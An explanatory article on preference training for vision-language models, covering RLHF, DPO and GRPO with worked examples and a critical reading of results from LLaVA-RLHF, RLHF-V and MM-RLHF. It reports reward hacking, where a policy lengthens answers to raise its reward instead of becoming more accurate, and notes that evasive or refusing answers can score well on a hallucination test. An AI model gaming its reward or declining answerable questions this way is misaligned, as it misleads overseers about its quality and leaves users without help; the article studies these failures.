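# Preference training of multimodal AI models and what it offers human-AI collaboration

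## How preference training works when a model takes in images

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to control problems, where people can recognise the behaviour they want more easily than they can specify it, and credits the release of ChatGPT with making it famous. Developers have since extended it from text to other media. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes one scheme that covers models that write text, draw pictures and produce speech. The simplest multimodal case is the vision-language model,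 which takes images and text and answers in text.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what the training is meant to fix. A user shows the model a photograph of a motorcycle parked at the side of a road, with nobody on it, and asks for the rider's gender. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, replied fluently that the rider was a woman. A version of LLaVA with better supervised training replied, also fluently, that the rider was a man.

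A hallucination is a statement that the image or other input does not support. A response is grounded when it depends on what the input shows. An answer can be true without being grounded. For example, a model that calls every banana yellow without using the picture will usually be right.

### From pixels to words

LLaVA has three parts. The first is an image encoder called CLIP, which had already learned to match pictures with captions. It cuts the picture into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The second part is a projection layer, a single linear map that converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The third part, the language model, reads the converted vectors and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer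 one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Write *I* for the image, *x* for the question and *y* for the answer, with *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on as its tokens. The model gives each possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and π is a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible response a probability. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) defines the state as the image, the question and the tokens so far, and the action as the choice of the next token. The image stays the same while the model's own text grows. Once a model has written "The person riding the motorcycle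 in the image is a", the text alone makes "man" or "woman" a likely next word, whatever the picture shows.

Some current models use a different layout. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, call LLaVA's design late fusion. In mid-fusion, features from the encoders enter the intermediate layers of a joint network, and in early fusion a single network handles every medium as tokens in one shared space. They find that the dominant arrangement for image understanding is still a vision encoder with a projection into the language model's space, and their examples include Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5. The choice of design has little effect on the mathematics of preference training, which needs only the probability of an answer given an image and a question.

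### How supervised training can teach a model to hallucinate

Before preference training, developers fine-tune the model on examples, each with an image $I$, an instruction $x$ and a target answer $y$. Training lowers the loss $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$, so the model learns to reproduce the target token by token.

Good targets are scarce. LLaVA's developers generated about 150,000 image dialogues by giving a text-only version of GPT-4 captions and object bounding boxes instead of the pictures. Sun and colleagues report that some of these dialogues do not match their images and are hard to filter out automatically. A model that imitates them learns to assert things the picture does not support.

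Accurate targets can have the same effect, because the person writing them doesn't know what the model can make out. Suppose a target answer gives the time on a distant clock, but the encoder reduces the clock to a blur. The loss falls only if the model puts probability on that exact time, so the best it can do is guess. Over many examples, it learns to guess when it can't make out a detail, and to phrase the guess as an observation. Sun and colleagues regard this kind of imitation as a fundamental cause of hallucination, alongside the poor data.

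They also tried cleaning the data. In preliminary tests, they used a reward model to discard 30, 50 or 70 percent of LLaVA's training examples and fine-tuned the model on the rest. It scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of answer quality, against 81.0 with the full data, and its scores on the hallucination tests hardly changed. They suggest that a model trained only on good examples gets no signal about which of its own statements are wrong, though they concede that their filter may have been too weak. Comparing two of the model's own answers does provide that signal.

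### Preference pairs and the reward model

RLHF starts from the supervised model. The model writes two answers to a question about an image, and a rater picks the better one. The resulting preference pair consists of the image, the question, the chosen answer *y*<sub>w</sub> and the rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub>. Which answer counts as better depends on the rater's instructions. Sun and colleagues told their raters to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only when the two answers tied on hallucinations.

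The next step is to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. Developers usually take a copy of the supervised model and add a layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, *r*(*I*, *x*, *y*). To connect these numbers with the raters' choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden strength $e^{r}$ and takes the probability that a rater prefers an answer to be that answer's share of the pair's total strength:

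$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid I, x) = \frac{e^{r(I,x,y_w)}}{e^{r(I,x,y_w)} + e^{r(I,x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)$$

In the motorcycle example, the rater chose "Nobody is riding the motorcycle" over "The rider is a woman", and the reward model currently scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted preference is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted preference would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training pushes to widen the gap in proportion to one minus the predicted preference, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the pairs that the reward model has in the wrong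 order change it most.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every possible answer about the motorcycle would not change any prediction, so this training does not make a score of 1.5 for an answer about the motorcycle comparable with a score of 3 for an answer about a photograph of a kitchen. The gap also does not show why one answer scored higher, because accuracy, tone and length all affect the same score and the loss has no term that separates them.

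### Optimizing the policy under a penalty

The supervised model now becomes the policy in training, while a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model. The policy should earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,x)}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid I,x)\big)$$

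The last term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the answers that the policy writes. In effect, the objective subtracts β times that logarithm from each answer's reward. If β is 0.1 and an answer is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its reward falls by 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The larger worry is reward hacking, in which the policy earns a higher reward while what the reward was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. With images, this risk can come from a reward model that starts as a copy of a poorly grounded model and inherits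 its weakness in reading images. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations.

Choosing a word is a discrete step, so developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. They use reinforcement learning instead, most often an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples answers, scores them and compares each result with a prediction from another network, the value model. It then makes tokens that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, while limiting the size of each update. To run PPO, Sun and colleagues had to fit four models into memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model.

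### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same objective can be reached without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), was designed for text, but the derivation goes through unchanged with the image as part of the input. For one image and one question, define a policy π* by

$$\pi^*(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\, e^{\,r(I,x,y)/\beta}$$

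where *Z*(*I*, *x*) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective of the previous section then rearranges into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(I,x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(I,x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. This policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, then at β = 1 the better answer gets 73 percent of their combined probability. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

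Nobody can compute *Z* in practice, because it runs over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair concern the same image and the same question, so *Z* cancels. With the trainable policy in place of π*, the loss becomes

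$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with β times the policy's log-ratio in place of the score. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. To reach a gap of 1 at β = 0.1, the odds between the chosen and the rejected answer must shift by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, as before. Spread over two answers of 20 tokens each, this requires only a small change per token. Each token in the chosen answer must become about 1.28 times as likely, and each token in the rejected answer must become less likely by the same factor.

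DPO needs two models in memory instead of PPO's four, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs, while PPO scores new answers from the policy as it changes. Including the image *I* in the formula does not guarantee that the policy uses it. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, notes that a model can learn the preference from language cues alone and ignore the visual evidence.

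### Group-relative policy optimization

A third algorithm keeps the fresh answers and drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) for mathematical problems in text, and developers of vision-language models have since taken it up. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's result is measured against the rest of the group. The difference, in units of the group's standard deviation, is the answer's advantage:

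$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the question is how many people are riding the motorcycle, and the known count is zero. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches that count and 0 otherwise. If the policy writes four answers and one is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
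|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| None | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Two | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| One | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes "None" more likely and the other answers less likely. In the whole-answer form that Lambert gives, with the image added, the policy maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid I,x)}$$

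where π<sub>old</sub> is the policy that wrote the answers. The clipping limits each step. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding any further rise in the probability of "None" once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. The penalty for leaving the reference model is the same as in RLHF, except that it sits in the loss and not in the reward.

Each answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the others, so when all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that only the KL term then changes the policy. Questions that are far too easy or far too hard are therefore wasted. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare results. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, and a single right answer among 64 would have an advantage of 7.9. Lambert describes this as a bias towards questions on which nearly all the answers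 agree. The variant Dr. GRPO removes the division, but this gives less weight to hard questions that only one or two samples got right.

There is also a limit to what the method can improve. In *DeepSeekMath*, training raised the accuracy of a majority vote among several sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The paper tentatively suggests that training made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, and added little to its basic ability. The experiment used text, but if the same holds for images, rewarding a model's answers will not teach it to see details that its encoder loses.

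### Preferred, correct and useful answers

PPO, DPO and GRPO all make a model more likely to produce the responses that the reward or preference label favours. Whether this helps anyone depends on what the reward or label measures. Collaboration means that a person and a model work towards one result, such as a diagnosis or an insurance report, and that the quality of this result is what matters. The person decides what to ask and how much of the answer to use.

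LLaVA was, by its developers' account, the first vision-language model trained with RLHF, and the training changed its answer about the motorcycle. The model replied that the image did not provide enough information to determine the rider's gender, that it showed only a parked motorcycle, that the rider could be a man, a woman or non-binary, and that assumptions about gender can do harm. A rater might well prefer this to the earlier answer, "a woman", and it is an improvement because the model no longer invents a gender. But the model never quite says that nobody is riding the motorcycle, which is the correct and shorter answer.

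Suppose the user is an insurance assessor who has to establish whether anyone was on the machine. She needs her mistaken premise corrected, preferably in the first sentence. If she has already seen that the seat is empty, the correct answer adds nothing to her report. She would gain more from a detail she had overlooked, or from a warning that the model cannot read the number plate and she should check it herself.

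Sun and colleagues observed that RLHF tends to make answers longer, and that longer answers may please users and automated judges while introducing more hallucinations. A preferred answer can therefore be less correct. They also found that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, their own test for hallucination. A model can avoid false statements by declining every question, but then it is no use to the user.

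The result of joint work also depends on the person's behaviour. If a more accurate model avoids only the mistakes that its user was already catching, the joint result does not improve. It may get worse if the remaining mistakes are harder to notice, or if the user stops checking because of the model's good record. Researchers call it complementarity when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

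### Three views on the source of the training signal

One view is that the training signal should come from human judgements of individual answers. A person looks at the image and the responses and says which response is better, or marks what is wrong with one. Nguyen and colleagues call human feedback the gold standard for open-ended tasks because it captures judgements that are hard to put into rules. They also note that annotation is slow and expensive, and that annotators disagree.

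Supporters of AI feedback and checkable rewards favor them because they don't need a person for every label. AI feedback is preference labels or scores from another model. A checkable reward comes from comparing an answer with a known correct one or running a fixed test, as in the motorcycle count above. Both are easy to repeat millions of times. However, the judging model has its own errors and biases, and a fixed test is possible only when someone can say in advance what counts as a right answer.

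The remaining view is that training should reward what the person and the model have achieved by the end of an interaction, because a rater who sees only one answer cannot tell whether it helped. This comes closest to the definition of collaboration, but outcomes are the hardest training signal to obtain. They arrive late, require real or simulated users, and do not show which reply made the difference.

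Developers can mix these sources. The model Seed1.5-VL, for example, combines RLHF with rewards from automatic verifiers, according to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models*. The disagreement is over which signal should take priority when they conflict. A rater might choose the considerate reply about the motorcycle, only "nobody" would match an answer key, and the remark about the number plate might have improved the assessor's finished report the most.

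## The case for human comparisons and corrections

Supporters of human feedback argue that people notice visual errors that models miss. Two descriptions of a photograph may differ in a single phrase, such as "behind the yacht" and "in front of the yacht", and a judge has to see the photograph accurately to tell which is right. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MM-RLHF* that models lack the fine perception this requires, and that only human annotation gives labels precise enough for training.

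One example is a geometry question that asks for the length of a side but omits information needed to calculate it. Two models gave an answer anyway. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, ranked one of these wrong answers first, while the human annotator pointed out that the question lacked necessary information. In another example, several models answered a question about something that did not appear in the picture, which the annotator noticed but the judging model did not. These examples do not show how often such errors happen.

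Researchers have collected human judgements in increasingly detailed forms, from a choice between two answers to a rewritten answer or a ranking with written reasons. The more detailed forms take annotators longer but give the model more information about what was wrong with an answer.

### Choosing the answer with fewer hallucinations

The simplest form of human feedback is a choice between two responses. For LLaVA-RLHF, the 2023 model that declined to guess the motorcyclist's gender, Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for about $3,000, or 30 cents each. They had the supervised model write new versions of the last reply in image conversations kept out of supervised training. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared two versions, judging hallucination before helpfulness. Under this rule, a dull but accurate answer should beat a lively one with an invented detail.

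The training data does not preserve that order of priority, because one reward model is trained on both kinds of judgement. Sun and colleagues considered training a separate reward model for honesty but left it for future work.

The instructions also contained a mistake. One worked example compared two descriptions of a sleeping cat. Its label marked the first as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation underneath, the first got the position of the cat's paws wrong and the second was factual. A worker who followed the label would have learned the opposite of the intended rule. This is only one example, but it shows that a human label depends on the instructions as well as on the worker's eyesight.

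### Showing the reward model captions and known answers

In early runs, the policy learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones, because the reward model was weak at spotting hallucinations. The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers. Sun and colleagues thought this was too expensive and not guaranteed to make the reward model better at reading images.

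They gave the reward model extra information instead, a method they call factually augmented RLHF. Many of the training photographs come from COCO, a large collection of labelled images, and have five captions each. The reward model receives these captions along with the image, the question and the answer. For questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, it receives three written explanations of the correct answer. It trains on the same 10,000 comparisons as before. The reward model gets the added text both in training and in use, but the policy never does.

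If the policy describes a woman riding the motorcycle but all five captions mention only a parked motorcycle, the reward model can find the error by comparing the response with the captions, even if it interprets the image poorly. But captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so this works only for details that somebody wrote down.

The reward also includes two fixed terms. When a question has a known answer, such as "yes" or option B, a correct response earns 2 points and a wrong one earns nothing. The second term is the response's length in tokens, divided by the maximum of 896 and multiplied by −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. An extra 100 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 1.1 points on a general question and 4.5 points in a detailed description, but raises it by 0.3 points on a reasoning question. An unfinished response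 loses 8 points. LLaVA-RLHF thus combines human preferences with checkable rewards, although researchers usually cite it as an example of human feedback.

### How much the feedback added to LLaVA

On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers relative to those of a text-only version of GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) version of LLaVA scored 81.0 and LLaVA-RLHF scored 94.1, but part of this gain came before any preference training, because Sun and colleagues first improved the supervised data by adding questions, answers and captions from existing human-labelled datasets. Their experiments make it possible to separate the effects of the two steps.

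| Training of the 7B model | LLaVA-Bench | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | |
| Better supervised data | 86.3 | +5.3 |
| RLHF with a 7B reward model | 87.8 | +1.5 |
| RLHF with a 13B reward model | 93.4 | +5.6 |
| Factual augmentation | 94.1 | +0.7 |

RLHF accounts for 7.8 of the 13.1 points. Most of those 7.8 points appeared only when the reward model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the same human labels helped much more with a larger reward model. In the 13B version of LLaVA, better supervised data raised the score only from 84.9 to 85.2, and RLHF then raised it to 95.6.

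The results for hallucination are weaker. Sun and colleagues' MMHal-Bench has 96 questions about images, covering eight kinds of error and twelve kinds of object. They chose questions that made the original 13B LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4 grades each response from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, using a list of the objects in the image and an answer written by a person. A grade of 3 or above means no hallucination, and more informative responses get higher grades within each half of the scale.

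RLHF raised the 7B model's average grade from 1.76 to 2.05, but the share of responses with a hallucination went from 67 to 68 percent. In the 13B model, the grade rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the share went from 55 to 57 percent. Grades can rise without a drop in hallucination because a response with a false statement moves from 0 to 2 if it becomes more informative. Hallucination had fallen clearly before RLHF, from 76 to 67 percent at 7B, with improved supervised data. The comparisons therefore made the answers more attractive and informative, but on this test they did not make hallucinating responses rarer, even though the raters had treated hallucination as the most important criterion.

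### Rewriting the wrong words

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, trace the weakness of comparisons to the label itself. They split the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour people want, such as accuracy. $Y_s$ is a superficial pattern that happens to be common in the chosen answers, such as a favourite word. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. A single label covers all three, so the model has to learn from many examples which part led to the label. If it learns $Y_s$ instead of $Y_p$, the result is reward hacking. Raters also have trouble choosing between long answers, because one may describe the people correctly but miscount the chairs, while the other does the reverse.

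Their annotators therefore corrected the model's answer. They rewrote only the wrong segments, and the corrected and original versions became the chosen and rejected answers. Because the rest of the wording stays the same, little remains of $Y_s$ and $Y_n$. The annotators corrected 1,400 responses from Muffin, an open vision-language model. These averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41 percent fixed wrong objects, 20 percent fixed wrong positions and 17 percent fixed wrong numbers.

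Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer with equal weight. Yu and colleagues give more weight to the corrected tokens. Write $y_u$ for the unchanged tokens, $y_c$ for the corrected ones and γ for the extra weight, which they set to 5. The score of an answer becomes

$$S_\theta(y) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_t \in y_u} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I,x,y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I,x,y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

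This score replaces the log-probability in the DPO loss for both the policy and the reference model. Dividing by *N* stops longer answers from getting higher scores.

Suppose the model wrote "A red motorcycle stands by the road with a man riding it", and the annotator changed "a man" to "no one". If each word counts as a token, the corrected answer has 12 tokens, 10 unchanged and 2 corrected, so *N* is 10 + 5 × 2 = 20. If the policy gives each unchanged token a log-probability of −0.3 and each corrected token −2, ordinary DPO would use the sum of the log-probabilities, −3 − 4 = −7. The weighted score is (−3 + 5 × (−4))/20 = −1.15.

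The two corrected words, "no" and "one", make up a sixth of the sentence and account for half of the total weight. If training raises their log-probabilities by 0.5 each, the weighted score rises by 5 × 1/20 = 0.25. The same rise in two unchanged tokens would add only 0.05. In ordinary DPO, either change would add 1.

Ordinary DPO already provides part of this emphasis. The first eight words are the same in both answers and have the same probabilities because nothing before them differs, so they cancel when the loss compares the two answers. The weighting therefore matters mainly for unchanged words after a correction, such as "riding it", whose probabilities do differ. Longer answers have more of these words.

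### What the 34.8 percent measures

The abstract of *RLHF-V* reports that the method cut the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8 percent. This figure is the relative fall in the share of responses with an object error, which went from 33.6 to 21.9 percent when Yu and colleagues had people mark the hallucinations in responses to 146 prompts. The share with a hallucination of any type fell from 74.7 to 55.5 percent.

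The full method also included fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images, with answers written by people. Further experiments show what each part contributed.

| Training | Responses with an object error | Responses with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin, the base model | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| Corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
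| Corrections with weighted DPO | 21.9% | 55.5% |

Half of the overall fall, 9.6 points, came with the VQAv2 fine-tuning, which was supervised and used no preferences. The corrections brought the other half and all of the improvement on objects. The weighting itself added 2 points, a difference of three responses out of 146, which is too few to show that weighted DPO is better than ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO did better on number errors, with 11.6 percent against 14.4 percent.

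Training on 200 corrections, though, gave Yu and colleagues' model a similar hallucination rate to training on 2,200 comparisons about hallucination from the LLaVA-RLHF data. They credit the corrections' clearer labels. Another reason may be that the corrections dealt with Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons were of answers from a different model.

They then tried copying a stronger model instead. Fine-tuning on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, pushed the share of responses with a hallucination back up from 55.5 to 75.3 percent. The model learned to mention more objects than it could reliably recognize. A correction requires less of the model because it changes a few words of an answer the model could already write. It can still require too much if the annotator supplies a detail that the encoder has lost.

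### Ranking answers with written reasons

Both of those systems date from 2023 and dealt mostly with hallucination in photographs. Zhang and colleagues asked whether human preferences could improve a model in all areas. They started from 10 million examples, grouped the images by similarity and sampled from each group to preserve variety. This left about 30,000 queries, including some 4,200 about video and 2,000 about safety. Large models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the answers.

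More than 50 annotators worked on these for two months. They rated each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, wrote down their reasons, and then ranked the answers. To make ties useful for training, annotators wrote a correct answer when all the answers to a question were equally bad, and added a deliberate error to create a worse answer when all were equally good. The rankings yielded more than 120,000 preference pairs, about four for each query.

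An ordinary reward model would use the rankings and ignore the reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to write a critique of an answer first, and then to score the answer with the critique in view. With *c* for the critique, the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid I,x,y,c_{<t}) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w,c_w) - r(I,x,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

The first part is supervised training on critiques, and the second is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. During training, the score depends on a critique taken from the annotations, so that the model's poor early critiques do not distort it. In use, it depends on the critique the model has just written. The annotators' comments were too short to teach the model much, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions to add no new judgements.

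Zhang and colleagues set aside 170 pairs from the dataset to test the reward model. The stricter measure counts a question as correct only if the model orders every pair of its answers correctly.

| Judge | Pairs in the right order | Questions with every pair right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 50% |
| Reward model without critiques | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' comments | 79% | 57% |
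| Trained on expanded comments | 85% | 67% |
| Expanded comments, with a human critique supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The gain from 50 to 67 percent suggests that the written reasons contain information that the rankings don't. The last row shows how much better the scores could be if the critiques were as good as the annotators', although an annotator's comment on an answer may also reveal how they ranked it.

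The table is less useful as evidence that people see more than models do. A judge is "right" here if it agreed with the annotators, so an annotator's mistake would count against GPT-4o. The results by question type also fit the argument poorly. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 95 percent of the pairs of long answers and only 56 percent of the short ones, although Zhang and colleagues describe long answers as particularly hard for a model to judge because the errors are small and scattered. Most categories had only ten questions, however. The new model's lead over GPT-4o did not carry over to a second benchmark for reward models, where it averaged 50 percent and GPT-4o averaged 62 percent.

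### Giving clear preferences more weight

A ranking of four answers produces up to six pairs, and they are not equally informative. The gap between the best and the worst answer is usually clear, while the gap between third and fourth place may be slight. Ordinary DPO treats all the pairs alike. Zhang and colleagues use their reward model to measure the margin δ, the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let it set the β of the DPO loss for each pair:

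$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\text{ori}}\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

They call this dynamic reward scaling. With their default settings, $\beta_{\text{ori}}$ is 0.1 and *w* and *k* are both 0.5. A pair with a margin of 0.5 gets a β of 0.111, and a pair with a margin of 4 gets 0.143. β never exceeds 0.15, which prevents a few extreme pairs from destabilizing training. It also never falls below 0.1, so a pair keeps its basic weight even when the reward model disagrees with the annotators.

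At the start of training, a pair's gradient is proportional to β, so a pair at 0.143 has a gradient 43 percent larger than one at 0.1. Later the effect reverses, because the DPO loss multiplies the shift in the odds between the two answers by β, and a pair with a higher β needs a smaller shift to reach the same loss. Clear preferences therefore have the most influence early in training.

The method depends on a good reward model. Zhang and colleagues first tried taking the margin from the policy's own log-ratios, as researchers had done with text models, but found that this did not help.

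### Two sets of headline figures

*MM-RLHF* reports its results twice, with different numbers. The abstract gives a 19.5 percent increase in conversational ability and a 60 percent improvement in safety, both for one model, LLaVA-OV-7B. The introduction gives an 11 percent gain in conversation and a 57 percent reduction in unsafe behaviour, which are averages over the models that Zhang and colleagues trained. They experimented with three, and the other two, LLaVA-OV-0.5B and InternVL-1B, have a billion parameters or fewer.

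The paper does not show how its percentages were calculated, but its detailed results allow a check. For conversation, one set of four of the seven reported scores gives a gain of 19.4 percent for LLaVA-OV-7B and a mean gain of 11.1 percent across the three models, which fits both headline figures. Using all seven scores lowers the LLaVA-OV-7B gain to 13.6 percent.

The safety figures do not fit as well.

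| Model | Unsafe behaviour before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 40.2% | 13.9% | 65% |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 65.4% | 47.1% | 28% |
| InternVL-1B | 46.6% | 38.9% | 17% |

These falls average 37 percent, well below 57 percent. Unsafe behaviour fell by less than half in both small models, although the paper states that it dropped by at least half. Only the 7B model showed a large improvement in safety. The abstract Zhang and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 leaves out all of the percentages.

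Most scores on the 27 benchmarks rose, often by less than a point. LLaVA-OV-7B got slightly worse on tests with high-resolution and real-world images. The pattern from LLaVA-RLHF recurred on MMHal-Bench, where LLaVA-OV-7B's average grade rose from 3.22 to 4.08 but the share of its responses with a hallucination stayed at 38.54 percent. People had judged answers for accuracy in both projects, and on this test both trained models gave more informative answers but did not hallucinate less often. On a separate test of image descriptions, the share with an invented object fell from 44.0 to 41.7 percent.

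### The cost of careful judgement

The main practical objections, which *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) raises again, are cost and disagreement. Costs vary widely between projects. LLaVA-RLHF paid 30 cents per comparison. In *MM-RLHF*, a question with long answers took an annotator more than 8 minutes on average, so the 9,575 such questions took almost 1,300 hours, not counting the short questions, videos or safety cases. An appendix gives the average as 6 minutes, which would still mean more than 950 hours. Each question yields several pairs, so the time per pair is closer to two minutes.

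*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that early multimodal datasets relied on human feedback and that developers then turned to labels from other models to save money.

Defenders of human feedback reply that fewer labels are needed when the labels are good, as the 200 corrections in *RLHF-V* suggest. They also argue that human labels can be used to train a reward model, which can then do much of the labelling. Zhang and colleagues, who propose this division of labour, tested it by having LLaVA-OV-7B write eight answers to each question, using reward models to rank them, and training on the resulting pairs. A better reward model helped a little, but the results were still far worse than those from training on the human-labelled pairs.

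They conclude that small models cannot yet improve themselves in this way. But the comparison changes both the judge and the answers being judged. The human-labelled pairs contained answers from much larger models, while the other pairs contained only answers from a 7B model. On hard multiple-choice questions, all eight of the 7B model's answers were sometimes wrong, so no judge could have found a good one. The human judgements may therefore explain only part of the difference.

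### When annotators disagree

Annotators disagree for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Sometimes one annotator has overlooked an error, which more time and a second look can fix. In *MM-RLHF*, eight experts checked the annotators' work and sent poor samples back. The paper does not report how often two annotators independently agreed, so readers cannot tell how well these checks worked.

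At other times both annotators have seen the same things but weigh them differently, with one preferring the fuller answer and the other the one with fewer mistakes. Sun and colleagues settled this in advance by ranking accuracy above helpfulness. Yu and colleagues largely avoided it, since annotators who correct a false statement need not decide how much it matters. But a correction can only repair what the answer already contains. It would not add the warning about an unreadable number plate that the insurance assessor needed, because omitting it is not a hallucination.

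A newer approach records the criterion behind each preference. For the benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators compare two responses and name the dimension on which one is better, such as relevance, coherence or visual quality. Two opposite labels can then both be right if one concerns relevance and the other visual quality. The same kind of comparison is used across tasks that include image generation, video understanding and audio generation. Annotators in *MM-RLHF* had also scored separate dimensions, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods make little use of those scores.

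### Whether the results outlast the models

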